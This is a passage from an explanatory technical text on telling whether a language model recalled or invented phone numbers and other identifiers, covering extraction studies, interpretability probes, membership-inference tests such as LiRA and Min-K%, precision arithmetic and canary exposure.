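| Diffusion, 170 million | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
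| Diffusion, 629 million | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion | 213 | 139 | 5 | 3 |
| LLaDA-8B | 179 | 122 | 23 | 17 |

The three small diffusion models produced no phone numbers even when the researchers lowered the required probability to 10%. By the formula above, none of the 3,000 correct numbers had a probability higher than about one in 95,000. A model that had learned only the right area codes and blocks would have done better, so this kind of prompt revealed very little knowledge of these numbers. The prompt may put diffusion models at a disadvantage, though. Luo, Yu and colleagues note that left-to-right training matches the task of continuing a text, whereas diffusion models learn to fill in blanks at random positions.

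The positive counts are harder to interpret. A 50% chance within 10,000 tries requires a *q* of only about one in 14,000, so a model that produces the first six digits correctly and the rest at random would pass. The 99% threshold requires a *q* of about one in 2,200, which rules out such guesses but not copying from a similar number in the prompt. The researchers removed prompts with a second email address from the email test, but they don't describe a similar filter for phone numbers. LLaDA-8B's 17 phone numbers may therefore include some reconstructed from a nearby fax number. Its results also aren't directly comparable with the others, because it was trained on roughly 150 times as much text as the left-to-right model.

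### Names and postcodes from hospital records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied models fine-tuned on sensitive documents, including a dataset of 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models learned to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so the personal details were in the input but not in the text the models learned to write. In the main test, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name and sampled 32 continuations at temperature 1.

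Thirty-two samples find a name with a *q* of 9% about 95% of the time, but one with a *q* of 1% only 28% of the time. The table shows the number of hits, with the number of distinct names in brackets. The summaries were private, so the original models had presumably never seen them.

| Llama model | Before training on the summaries | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 82 (37) | 71 (46) |
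| 3 billion parameters | 164 (77) | 133 (50) |
| 8 billion parameters | 478 (101) | 226 (58) |

The 71 hits after the extra training can't be read as 71 leaks, because the first column shows that the original model got even more names right. It probably did so because some names are common and others can be inferred from the preceding text. Greedy decoding gave one hit both before and after the extra training, so sampling added about as many lucky hits as possible leaks. The extra training did raise the likelihood of the correct names, which could mean that the model memorized some of them or that it learned where names appear in the hospital's letters.

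Comparing the trained model with the original also helps in judging a reworded prompt. Szep and colleagues counted outputs that contained any name in the dataset, not just the correct one. One new wording raised this count from 1,604 to 46,186 for the trained 1-billion-parameter model and from 1,940 to 45,637 for the original. The researchers take such increases as a sign that the standard prompt underestimates memorization, but most of the extra matches are probably common names, since the original model's count rose nearly as much.

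Names aren't formatted identifiers, but the study also reports greedy-decoding results for other types of data. The original 1-billion-parameter model reproduced postcodes 775 times, though only 19 different ones, and the trained model did so 30 times. The original model can't have recalled them from the summaries, but it may have worked them out from a town's name or repeated a few common ones. For the remaining types, which include phone numbers and email addresses, the count rose from zero with the original model to three with the trained one, too few to estimate how often the training led to recall.

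### Why an emitted number is usually a likely one

These three studies started with details from known documents and measured how often a model produced them. After an incident, an evaluator has to start with the model's output, so a high probability means something different.

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to one phone number for the museum. If the evaluator wrote down the museum's real number beforehand and it matches, this is strong evidence of recall. Even if the model had learned the museum's area code and block, an arbitrary preference would match the last four digits only about once in 10,000 times. If the evaluator instead takes the number from the model's answer, the 30% is much less surprising, because models mostly output numbers to which they assign high probability, and the model would have produced this one just as often if its digits had been arbitrary.

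Because of this *selection problem*, high likelihood alone can't show that the model recalled a number. Repeated sampling doesn't solve the problem. If the model gives its most common number 90 times in 300 answers, the evaluator has accurately measured how often the model produces it but still has only one number to explain. If that number appears in a training corpus, it counts as one match, which is as likely to be a coincidence as if the model had given the number once.

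### Changing the name, the wording and the model

Controls can show what the preference depends on. The simplest is to ask for the phone numbers of other museums, including invented ones, and to make a general request that names no museum, like the extractable prompts of Luo, Chen and colleagues. If (202) 555-0142 comes up just as often, it is a default answer with no special link to the Norvale Museum.

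The Spanish engineer's callers accidentally ran a version of this test, since they were looking for unrelated businesses and all got his number. This makes it less likely that the models had memorized the number as belonging to one particular shop. It doesn't show whether the models invented a number that they tend to repeat or memorized it from an old directory entry and attached it to many businesses, because a number that models give by default can also be memorized.

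If the number appears only for the Norvale Museum, the model might still default to a different arbitrary number for each name. To help check this, the evaluator can reword the request, for example by asking in another language or having the model complete a contact page. A well-memorized number should often reappear after these changes, and is more likely to do so than an arbitrary one. However, a number that disappears may still be memorized, like the UUIDs that the Hubble models couldn't complete from a name alone.

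Instead of retraining, the evaluator can use less compute by checking the number's probability under a reference model that was not trained on the record, such as an older version from before the museum had the number. If the reference model gives it a similar probability, the record isn't needed to explain the output. A much lower probability makes recall more plausible but doesn't isolate the record's effect, because the two models will also differ in size, training methods and other data. Likelihood-based membership tests have the same problem.

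The choice of tokens to score can also change whether an identifier is judged to be memorized. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) presents three case studies with artificial secrets. In each, the average likelihood over a 20-token window led to a different conclusion from the likelihood of the whole secret or a test of exact recall. A phone number can be shorter than 20 tokens, which is another reason to score all of its tokens and no others.

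### Features for familiar names

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also examine its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while producing an output. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks hidden states down into *features*, patterns that each tend to be active for a recognizable kind of text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline to answer nearly every question. Strengthening a "known" feature led it to make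 up facts about a player who doesn't exist.

Another feature, in an earlier Gemma model, predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.73, the feature would often misjudge individual answers.

In 2025, researchers found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which follows how features activate or suppress one another. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default in a chat, and features for familiar names suppress them. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. When the familiarity features were suppressed, the model eventually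 declined to answer.

A model could fail in the same way when asked for a big company's helpline number. The company's name is familiar, so the model answers even if it never memorized the number. These features would therefore be better evidence that the name is familiar than that the number is memorized.

### Probes for fabricated details

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict something, such as whether a detail is fabricated. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on names, organizations, places, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail and label it by whether it found support.

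On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers, reached 0.71. The probe scores every token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens. This scoring could suit phone numbers, because a made-up ending might score high even when the area code is correct.

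But the labels mark whether a detail is true, not whether the model recalled it. A phone number that the model recalled from a deleted web page would count as fabricated if the search found no support for it. The labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labeling process caught 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when a false answer comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject, the model's internal processing closely resembles that for a correct answer. False answers without such an association look different and are easier to detect. This resemblance is a more basic limit on using internal signals for fact-checking, but it might help an evaluator who is looking for recall, since a memorized number attached to the wrong shop should resemble other recalled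 facts. It wouldn't prove recall, however, because a strong association could also supply a helpline's opening digits while the model makes up the rest.

Some probes score much higher on easier tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.998 on a set built from 78 facts about capitals, chemical elements, books and planets. The researchers wrote both the true and the false answers, such as Paris and Berlin for the capital of France, which makes the task very different from recognizing that a model has just made up four digits.

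Two other studies are more closely related to identifiers. *HalluSAE* (2026) links particular features to errors in which a model replaces one number with another. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) finds internal patterns that increase leakage of personal data across many prompts. Neither provides a way to tell whether a single number in a model's output was recalled or invented.

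An evaluator therefore has no published error rate for these detectors on phone numbers, identity numbers or access keys. The Hubble models would be good for measuring one because their training data contains artificial email addresses and UUIDs in known quantities. Researchers could train a probe on some of the planted values and on values the models made up, then test it on records it hasn't seen. They would have to match formats and prompts across the two groups, or the probe might learn to recognize the biography template instead of recall.

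### Asking the model where the number came from

As Meta AI's contradictory explanations for the Oxfordshire number showed, a chatbot's account of where it got a number is weak evidence.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a simpler kind of self-report by asking Gemma 2, as a yes-or-no question, whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city. The model leaned toward "yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about. Strengthening the "known" feature pushed it slightly further toward "yes", so its answers depend a little on the internal signal for familiarity.

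A model's self-reports about remembering an identifier might contain some information, but an evaluator would first have to measure how much. The evaluator could ask the same neutral question about identifiers planted in the training data that the model can reproduce and about ones it has just invented. If the model answers that it remembers both kinds equally often, its answers are useless as evidence of recall.

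An explanation is more helpful if it contains something to check, such as a web address. The model may have invented the address too, but the evaluator can see whether the page exists, whether it contains the number and whether the product opened it before answering.

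## Membership inference on short formatted strings

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. An evaluator can try it when they can read the model's token probabilities but can't search the data itself. A text that was in the data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*. Most methods rely on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Researchers designed most of these methods for whole passages, which provide many more token probabilities than a phone number does.

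Even a perfect membership test would show only that a number was in the training data, not that the model recalled it.

### The test and its error rates

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set up the task as a hypothesis test. Imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the text *x* and flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it. The evaluator computes a score from the model and the text, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

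true positive rate = P(score passes | model trained with *x*)

false positive rate = P(score passes | model trained without *x*).

A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the first against the second at every threshold, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. This is the same measure as the AUC used for the hallucination probes, but here it compares members with non-members. A value of 0.5 again means guessing.

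A test's AUROC may not show whether to trust its claim that a particular text was in the training data. A test that identifies a tenth of the members without any false positives and guesses on everything else has an AUROC of only 0.55, but a test that is slightly better than guessing on every text can have the same AUROC and never give a trustworthy answer. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%, where guessing would also give a true positive rate of 1%.

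### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the *loss*, the average negative log-likelihood per token of a text with *n* tokens:

*L*(*x*) = −log p(*x*) / *n*.

A low loss suggests membership, but common phrases have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on the particular copy being tested. The other scores in the table are meant to correct for this.

| Score | Formula | Comparison |
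|---|---|---|
| Loss | *L*(*x*) | none |
| Compression | *L*(*x*) / zlib(*x*) | size of the text in bytes after compression with the program zlib |
| Reference model | *L*(*x*) − *L*ref(*x*) | loss under another model |
| Neighborhood | *L*(*x*) − average *L*(*x*′) | loss on slightly altered copies *x*′ |
| Min-K% | average of −log p over the least likely *k*% of tokens | ignores the easy tokens |

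Min-K%++ also looks at the least likely tokens, but it first compares each one with the alternatives at the same position:

*z*ᵢ = (log p(*t*ᵢ) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ.

Here *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all tokens the model could have written at position *i*, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest *k*% of these values, and a high score suggests membership.

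Some of these corrections do little for digits, and some can make the results worse. Any ten digits compress to nearly the same size, so dividing by that size hardly changes the ranking of phone numbers. Min-K%++ can rank them in the wrong order. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 95% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the digit's *z* is 0.23. If the correct digit gets 11% and each of the others gets 9.9%, *z* is 2.8. The digit that the model has almost certainly learned is therefore scored as less likely to be a member.

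### The likelihood-ratio attack

All the scores above use one threshold for every text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains why this fails. Some texts are easy to predict even for models that never saw them, and others stay hard to predict after training, so a loss that is typical for one text can be unusually low for another.

The paper's likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, gives each text its own baseline. The evaluator trains many reference models on random halves of a large dataset, so that about half of them saw any given text. They score the text under each model and fit one curve to the scores from models trained with it and another to the scores from models trained without it. The membership score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the value the target model gives:

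Λ(*x*) = p(score | trained with *x*) / p(score | trained without *x*).

Suppose that models trained without a certain phone number give it a log-likelihood of about −10, that models trained with it give about −8, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the target model gives −7, that value is about six times as likely for a model trained with the number as for one trained without it. If the target model gives −9, the ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence for or against membership.

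Like counterfactual memorization, LiRA compares models trained with a given string to models trained without it. But LiRA uses the comparison to infer whether another model, whose training data is unknown, was trained on that string. This works only if the reference models closely resemble that model.

### Near-random results on pretraining data

In the first broad test on large language models, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) applied the five scores in the table to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Members were passages of up to 200 words from the Pile's training set, and non-members came from its test set. The results were discouraging, with no score reaching an AUROC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, AUROCs for the largest model trained on deduplicated data ranged from 0.511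 for the neighborhood score to 0.558 for the reference-model score.

Duan and colleagues found two likely causes. The first is that developers train on huge datasets and usually go through them about once, which leaves little trace of most passages. In a separate set of models, the scores worked better the more times training repeated the same data. The second is that members and non-members overlap, so a non-member may consist largely of text the model has seen. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the GitHub non-members.

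The scores were also very sensitive to small edits. When the researchers replaced one token in each member passage with a random one, the loss score classified the edited passages as non-members, even at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives. Yet an edited passage would leak nearly the same information as the original. A random token is more out of place than a changed digit, but an evaluator who scores a phone number inside a reconstructed sentence has the same problem if the wording differs from the original.

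### How date differences inflated earlier results

Some earlier studies reported AUROC values above 0.7 for pretrained models. Their members dated from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. This guarantees that the non-members are new to the model, but the non-members also mention new events and use new terms, which makes them harder to predict for any model trained before the cutoff.

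Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by changing the non-members while keeping the model and the source the same. The table shows the AUROC on Wikipedia articles for the 12-billion-parameter model. The middle column uses only non-members in which at most a fifth of the seven-word runs also occurred in the training data. The last column uses articles created from August 2023 onward as non-members, while the members date from before March 2020.

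| Score | Ordinary non-members | Low-overlap non-members | Later articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighborhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The model hadn't changed, so better membership detection can't explain the improvement. With later articles, the scores mostly measure how old a text is.

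Phone numbers can produce the same illusion. If an evaluator compares numbers from an old directory with numbers published last month, the newer list will contain more numbers from recently opened area codes and blocks. A model will give those numbers a low probability even if it memorized nothing from the directory.

### Strong attacks at scale

Duan and colleagues tested scores that take little compute, so a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) by running LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained over 4,000 reference models on web text, each on up to about 50 million documents. Most attacks used 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely helped.

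For models trained once through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUROC was better than guessing but always below 0.7.

| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack worked better when models were trained on the same data more than once. Its AUROC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset and 0.744 against the same model trained twice on half of it. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

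LiRA's decisions about individual texts were less reliable than these averages suggest. For many training texts, the probability that LiRA would correctly call them members was close to 0.5. Retraining the target model with the data in a different order could reverse the decision, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. An evaluator who wants to know whether one person's phone number was in the training data needs such an individual decision. Longer texts also tended to be easier to identify, so a ten-digit number would probably be harder.

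The researchers then looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. Training can therefore leave a detectable trace of a text that the model would almost never generate, so a positive membership result is weak evidence that the model can recall an identifier in that text.

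These models are far smaller than commercial ones. When Hayes and colleagues increased the model size and kept the dataset fixed, the true positive rate rose, but developers usually enlarge the dataset along with the model. Nobody has trained the hundred or more reference models needed to run the same attack on a current commercial model.

### Email passages in 25 languages

In their cue-overlap study, Luo and colleagues also tried membership inference on passages that contain personal data. They collected about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, each at most 150 tokens long with an email address near the middle. Half were in the mGPT models' training data and half were not.

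They ran eight attacks, including the six single-model scores described above. The seventh, DC-PDD, adjusts token probabilities for how common each token is in the language. The eighth, their own variant of the neighborhood score, changes only the personal details in a passage, replacing names and email addresses with synthetic ones and phone numbers and dates with random ones. If the model had memorized the original details, its loss should be clearly lower on the original passage than on the altered copies.

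The average AUROC values all fell between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers had subtracted any value below 0.5 from 1, so 0.45 became 0.55, which makes small departures from chance look slightly better than they are. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the true positive rate at 1% false positives ranged from 1.3% for the compression score to 1.7% for the swapped-details and reference-model scores. At 0.1% false positives, the highest rate was 0.37%.

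Of the eight attacks, the swapped-details attack comes closest to testing an identifier, so its failure is informative. But most addresses in a web corpus appear on few pages, and the average over all of them could hide a few well-memorized ones. The attack doesn't work on typical addresses, but it could still work on an address that occurs hundreds of times.

### Entity-level tests and fine-tuned models

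Membership inference works better on fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes this to fine-tuning datasets being much smaller and to developers often training on them several times. It also notes that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, may reduce memorization.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares many attacks in this setting. Its own method puts related text in the prompt, such as altered versions of the candidate, and measures how much the candidate's likelihood changes. The table shows true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate for a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

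| Attack | Healthcare data | Medical instructions | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.2% | 26.6% | 8.8% |
| Compression | 3.6% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Min-K% | 4.6% | 28.8% | 10.4% |
| Min-K%++ | 3.4% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Neighborhood | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| In-context probing with altered versions | 17.2% | 32.6% | 51.8% |

Some of these rates are more than ten times what Luo and colleagues measured. But they still apply to whole records, and a record can be recognizable by its wording even if the model has learned none of its digits.

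In *EL-MIA*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) tested membership for the identifier itself. They trained Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters for four passes on sentences with labeled personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. For each test, they kept the sentence fixed and replaced one detail with another of the same type. The evaluator had to decide which version was in the training data.

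The usual scores had limited success on this task. One of the researchers' own methods compares the candidate *e* with *N* similar values *e*′ in the same sentence *S*:

score = log p(*e* | *S*) − log [average of p(*e*′ | *S*)].

Comparing a candidate identifier with alternatives in the same text removes the effect of the surrounding words, which are the same for every value. The experiments used five alternatives per candidate, matched on features such as type and token length. A variant scores only the words that follow the identifier, because a model that memorized the sentence should assign them a higher probability after the correct value. Satvaty and colleagues report that these simple methods detect membership better than existing ones.

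The source of the wrong values also varied. In the easiest version, the model had never seen them. In the hardest, it had seen them in other sentences, so it could score well only if it had learned which value went with which sentence. Similarly, a model might recognize two real phone numbers equally well but be unable to tell which one belongs to a particular pharmacy.

In the experiment, the evaluator has the original sentence with only one detail missing. After an incident like the Spanish engineer's, nobody knows whether there was an original sentence, or what it said. Four passes over a small dataset also make memorization much more likely than one pass over a web corpus does.

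The highest AUC in recent work, 0.97, comes from a test on people that uses only generated text. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) give a model a name and a few facts, ask about the person with prompts modeled on police interview techniques, and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. A classifier then decides whether the training data contained information about that person. The AUC was lower for organizations.

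This doesn't apply to identifiers, because the theoretical case for the method assumes that a model never produces facts about someone absent from its training data, and models readily invent phone numbers. Like the features for familiar names, a positive result could show that the model was trained on text about the engineer, but not that it learned his number.

### Why identifiers are a hard case

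Only a few tokens in a passage show whether the model has memorized a short string. In the earlier example, the six tokens of the Norvale Museum's phone number had an average loss of 0.03 if the model had recalled the number and 1.62 if it had invented the ending. If the number appears in a passage with 94 other tokens whose average loss is 2.5, the average loss of the whole passage is 2.35 with the recalled number and 2.45 with the invented ending. Ordinary differences in wording between two web pages can easily change the average loss by more than 0.10.

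Scoring only the number's own tokens avoids this dilution, but the context still affects their probabilities. Luo and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of a personal detail rose with its cue overlap in nearly the same way for details inside and outside the training data. A number that follows a similar fax number will therefore get a high score whether or not it is a member.

Phone numbers that share a prefix cause a similar problem. If a hospital has published 300 numbers with the same first six digits, a model trained on those pages will give a higher probability to every number in the block, including those absent from its training data. An evaluator who uses random numbers from other cities as non-members will mistake this effect for evidence of membership. Non-members from the same block are a fairer comparison, but only their last four digits can distinguish them from members.

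Non-members, meaning strings known to be absent from the training data, are hard to find for a commercial model. A phone number that a carrier assigned after the training cutoff may have had an earlier owner, and an unassigned Social Security number may have appeared online as an order number. The evaluator can't rule out either possibility without access to the training data. Numbers reserved for fiction don't work as non-members either, because they appear in the scripts and manuals that models are trained on.

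It can also be unclear what counts as a member, because a shop's phone number may appear on its own site and in forty directories. As with counterfactual memorization, the evaluator has to treat all these documents as one unit, or LiRA will give a ratio near 1 even if the target model recalls the number perfectly.

Finally, the selection problem also applies here, because published error rates are for candidates that researchers chose without looking at the model's output. Suppose a model arbitrarily gives one four-digit ending a probability of 30% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 9,999. The formula from Satvaty and colleagues gives this ending a score of about 8.4, far above the zero expected if all endings were equally likely. A test with a 1% false positive rate on ordinary non-members could therefore have a much higher false positive rate on invented numbers that the model tends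 to repeat.

### How often a positive result is right

Even with reliable error rates, most positive results are wrong if few of the numbers are recalled. The share of positive results that are right is the test's *precision*:

precision = *m* × TPR / [*m* × TPR + (1 − *m*) × FPR],

where *m* is the share of emitted numbers that are recalled, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose that *m* is 1.6%, roughly the share of verified values that Makhlouf and colleagues found with GPT-Neo-1.3B, and that a test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of 10,000 emitted numbers, 160 are recalled and 9,840 are not. The test picks out 16 of the recalled numbers and about 98 of the others, so it is right in 16 of 114 cases, or 14%.

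The next table applies the formula to three tests, each with a 1% false positive rate. The calculations assume that each test would perform as well on emitted phone numbers as on the passages or records the researchers used, which is optimistic for the reasons above.

| Test | True positive rate | Precision if 1.6% are recalled | If 10% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on email passages | 1.7% | 2.7% | 16% | 63% |
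| Worked example | 10% | 14% | 53% | 91% |
| In-context probing, fine-tuned on news | 51.8% | 46% | 85% | 98% |

The last column corresponds to a typical benchmark, where half the candidates are members. This difference in the share of members is why a test can do well in a paper and be of little use after an incident. The 1,000 top-rated texts in the LiRA experiment also came from an evenly split pool. If only 1.6% of that pool had been members, about 4% of the texts with equally high scores would have been members, instead of 71%.

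A negative result is even less informative. In the worked example, 144 of the 9,886 numbers that fail the test are recalled, or 1.5%, almost the same proportion as before the test.

For 90% precision in the worked example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.018% with no loss of true positives. To show that a test meets this standard, an evaluator would need to run it on roughly 17,000 known non-members and get no false positives.

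### Can a test prove training?

Someone who accuses a developer of training on a particular text needs to show that their test has a low false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference can't show this for commercial models. The rate depends on how models trained *without* the text would behave, and outsiders can't produce such models. They don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and even one training run would cost too much.

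Researchers have tried to estimate a membership test's false positive rate from other texts that the model hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues give a simple counterexample. One text is never in the training data but gets a low loss in half of all training runs, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. A test based on low loss has a false positive rate of 50% on this text, but an estimate from the other texts would be zero. A phone number that happens to get a low loss is a realistic version of this case. Testing thousands of other numbers would not reveal that the low loss on this one is arbitrary.

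Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the date differences, but works only for texts from that short period. If developers collected a source long before the official cutoff, none of the supposed members from that source are in the data.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication also affects other documents that a model may train on. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published name if it had trained on reviews and fan pages. Similarly, a model could learn a shop's number from directories without training on the shop's website. This makes the test misleading as evidence that the model trained on the website, but it isn't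 a problem if the question is only whether the model recalled the number from somewhere.

Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit code to an article, hidden from readers. Later it ranks all billion possible codes by their likelihood under the model. For any model that has not been influenced by the code, at most *k* codes can be in the top *k*, and the true code is equally likely to be any of the billion. Therefore

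false positive rate ≤ *k* / (number of possible codes).

The chance of the true code ranking in the top 1,000 by accident is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to train another model or know anything about the developer's data. The proof requires the publisher to draw the code at random and make sure it doesn't affect what other people write.

Some real identifiers come close to meeting these conditions. If a company generated an access key at random, it could compare the key with 9,999 others made the same way. The real key would rank first by chance once in 10,000 times. A high rank would show that the key had reached the training data in some form, but not through which document. Because of the selection problem, the company must choose the key before it looks at the model's output.

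Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction of a long passage as evidence. If an evaluator tries |*P*| prompts and a set *U* of outputs would be about equally plausible, the chance of an accidental match is at most about |*P*| / |*U*|. This chance is negligible for a passage of several sentences because *U* is so large. But a phone number whose first six digits are easy to guess has only 10,000 possible endings, so 500 prompts could produce a particular person's number by accident up to 5% of the time. Their other alternative is a statistical watermark, which spreads a faint pattern over the word choices in a text. It is unsuitable for an existing identifier because changing a digit produces a different identifier.

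In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) agree that most apparent successes of membership inference come from badly designed experiments, but argue that the method works if an evaluator tests many documents together. The arithmetic supports this. If a score is normally distributed and has an AUROC of 0.55 on single records, the averages for members and non-members differ by only 0.18 standard deviations. Over 1,000 independent records, that difference is 5.6 times the standard error of the average. A company could use this to investigate whether a model was trained on its customer database, provided it has comparable records that the developer could not have obtained, but it couldn't tell which customers' phone numbers the model had learned.

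Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference where researchers control the training and can therefore measure the false positive rate directly. They also accept it as a filter before a check that takes more work. In the worked example, an evaluator who looks up only the 114 numbers that pass the test will find a recalled number about once every seven lookups, compared with about once every 60 without the filter. The filter would miss 90% of the recalled numbers, so it could help find examples but not show that a model has none.

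## Canary exposure

A developer who controls the training data can avoid many of the problems with membership inference by planting the identifiers in advance. A *canary* is an artificial record that contains a random secret, such as the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The developer can compare the secret with the numbers that weren't drawn, as a publisher can with a random code hidden in an article, and so doesn't have to train a second model without the record.

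*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method and a score called *exposure*, which measures how high the secret ranks among its alternatives.

### From rank to bits

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a format with a blank in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. The set of all values that could fill the blank is the *randomness space*, *R*. Here it has a billion members.
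2. Draw one value at random, with every value equally likely.
3. Insert the completed sentence into the training data a set number of times.
4. Train the model exactly as the final model will be trained.
5. Compute the probability of the sentence with each possible value, sort the values from most to least likely, and find the canary's rank.

Exposure converts the rank into a measure of how much the model helps someone guess the secret. Without the model, a guesser needs |*R*| / 2 tries on average. With the model, the guesser can try the likeliest values first and reaches the secret after as many tries as its rank. The model therefore reduces the work by a factor of (|*R*| / 2) / rank. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank − 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the constant to get

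exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank.

With a billion candidates, rank 1 gives an exposure of 29.9 bits, rank 1,000 gives 19.9, and a rank in the middle of the list gives 1. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary.

The canary 281265017 reached rank 1 in a model with about 600,000 parameters, trained on five megabytes of financial news. The researchers confirmed this by scoring all one billion candidates. They also added one sentence containing 078-05-1120, the Social Security number from the Woolworth wallets, to the same news text and trained a model on it. When they prompted that model with the sentence up to "078-", it produced the rest of the number under greedy decoding.

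### Near misses

Carlini and colleagues report each sentence's *log-perplexity*, which is the negative of its base-2 log-likelihood, so a lower value means a more likely sentence. The table shows the canary and some of the runners-up.

| Number | Log-perplexity | Relation to the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 281265017 | 14.63 | the canary itself |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | one digit changed |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | one digit changed |
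| 286265117 | 20.65 | two digits changed |
| 528126501 | 20.88 | shifted one place, with a 5 in front |

The canary is about 15 times as likely as the nearest variant, a difference of 3.93 bits (2^3.93). No training document contained that variant, but the model still makes it at least 2,600 times as likely as it would be if all nine-digit numbers were equally likely.

A model can output a number that isn't in its training data because it memorized a similar one. An exact search of that data would find nothing, so an evaluator would class the number as invented. That label is correct for the person who holds the number, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model memorized private records, because the output reveals eight of the nine digits of somebody else's number.

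Searching for near misses as well as exact matches works only for long identifiers. A nine-digit number has 81 neighbors that differ from it in one digit. If a corpus contains 5% of all nine-digit strings, an invented number or one of its neighbors will appear in it about 98% of the time, so a match is useless as evidence of memorization. A 16-digit number has 144 neighbors, but if the corpus contains 50 million distinct 16-digit strings, the chance of an accidental match is less than one in a million.

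### Estimating the rank

Scoring a billion candidates is feasible for a tiny model but not for a large one, and a 16-digit format has ten million times as many. Carlini and colleagues give two ways to estimate exposure from a sample. Both rest on the fact that rank / |*R*| is the share of candidates at least as likely as the canary, so that

exposure = −log₂ (share of candidates at least as likely as the canary).

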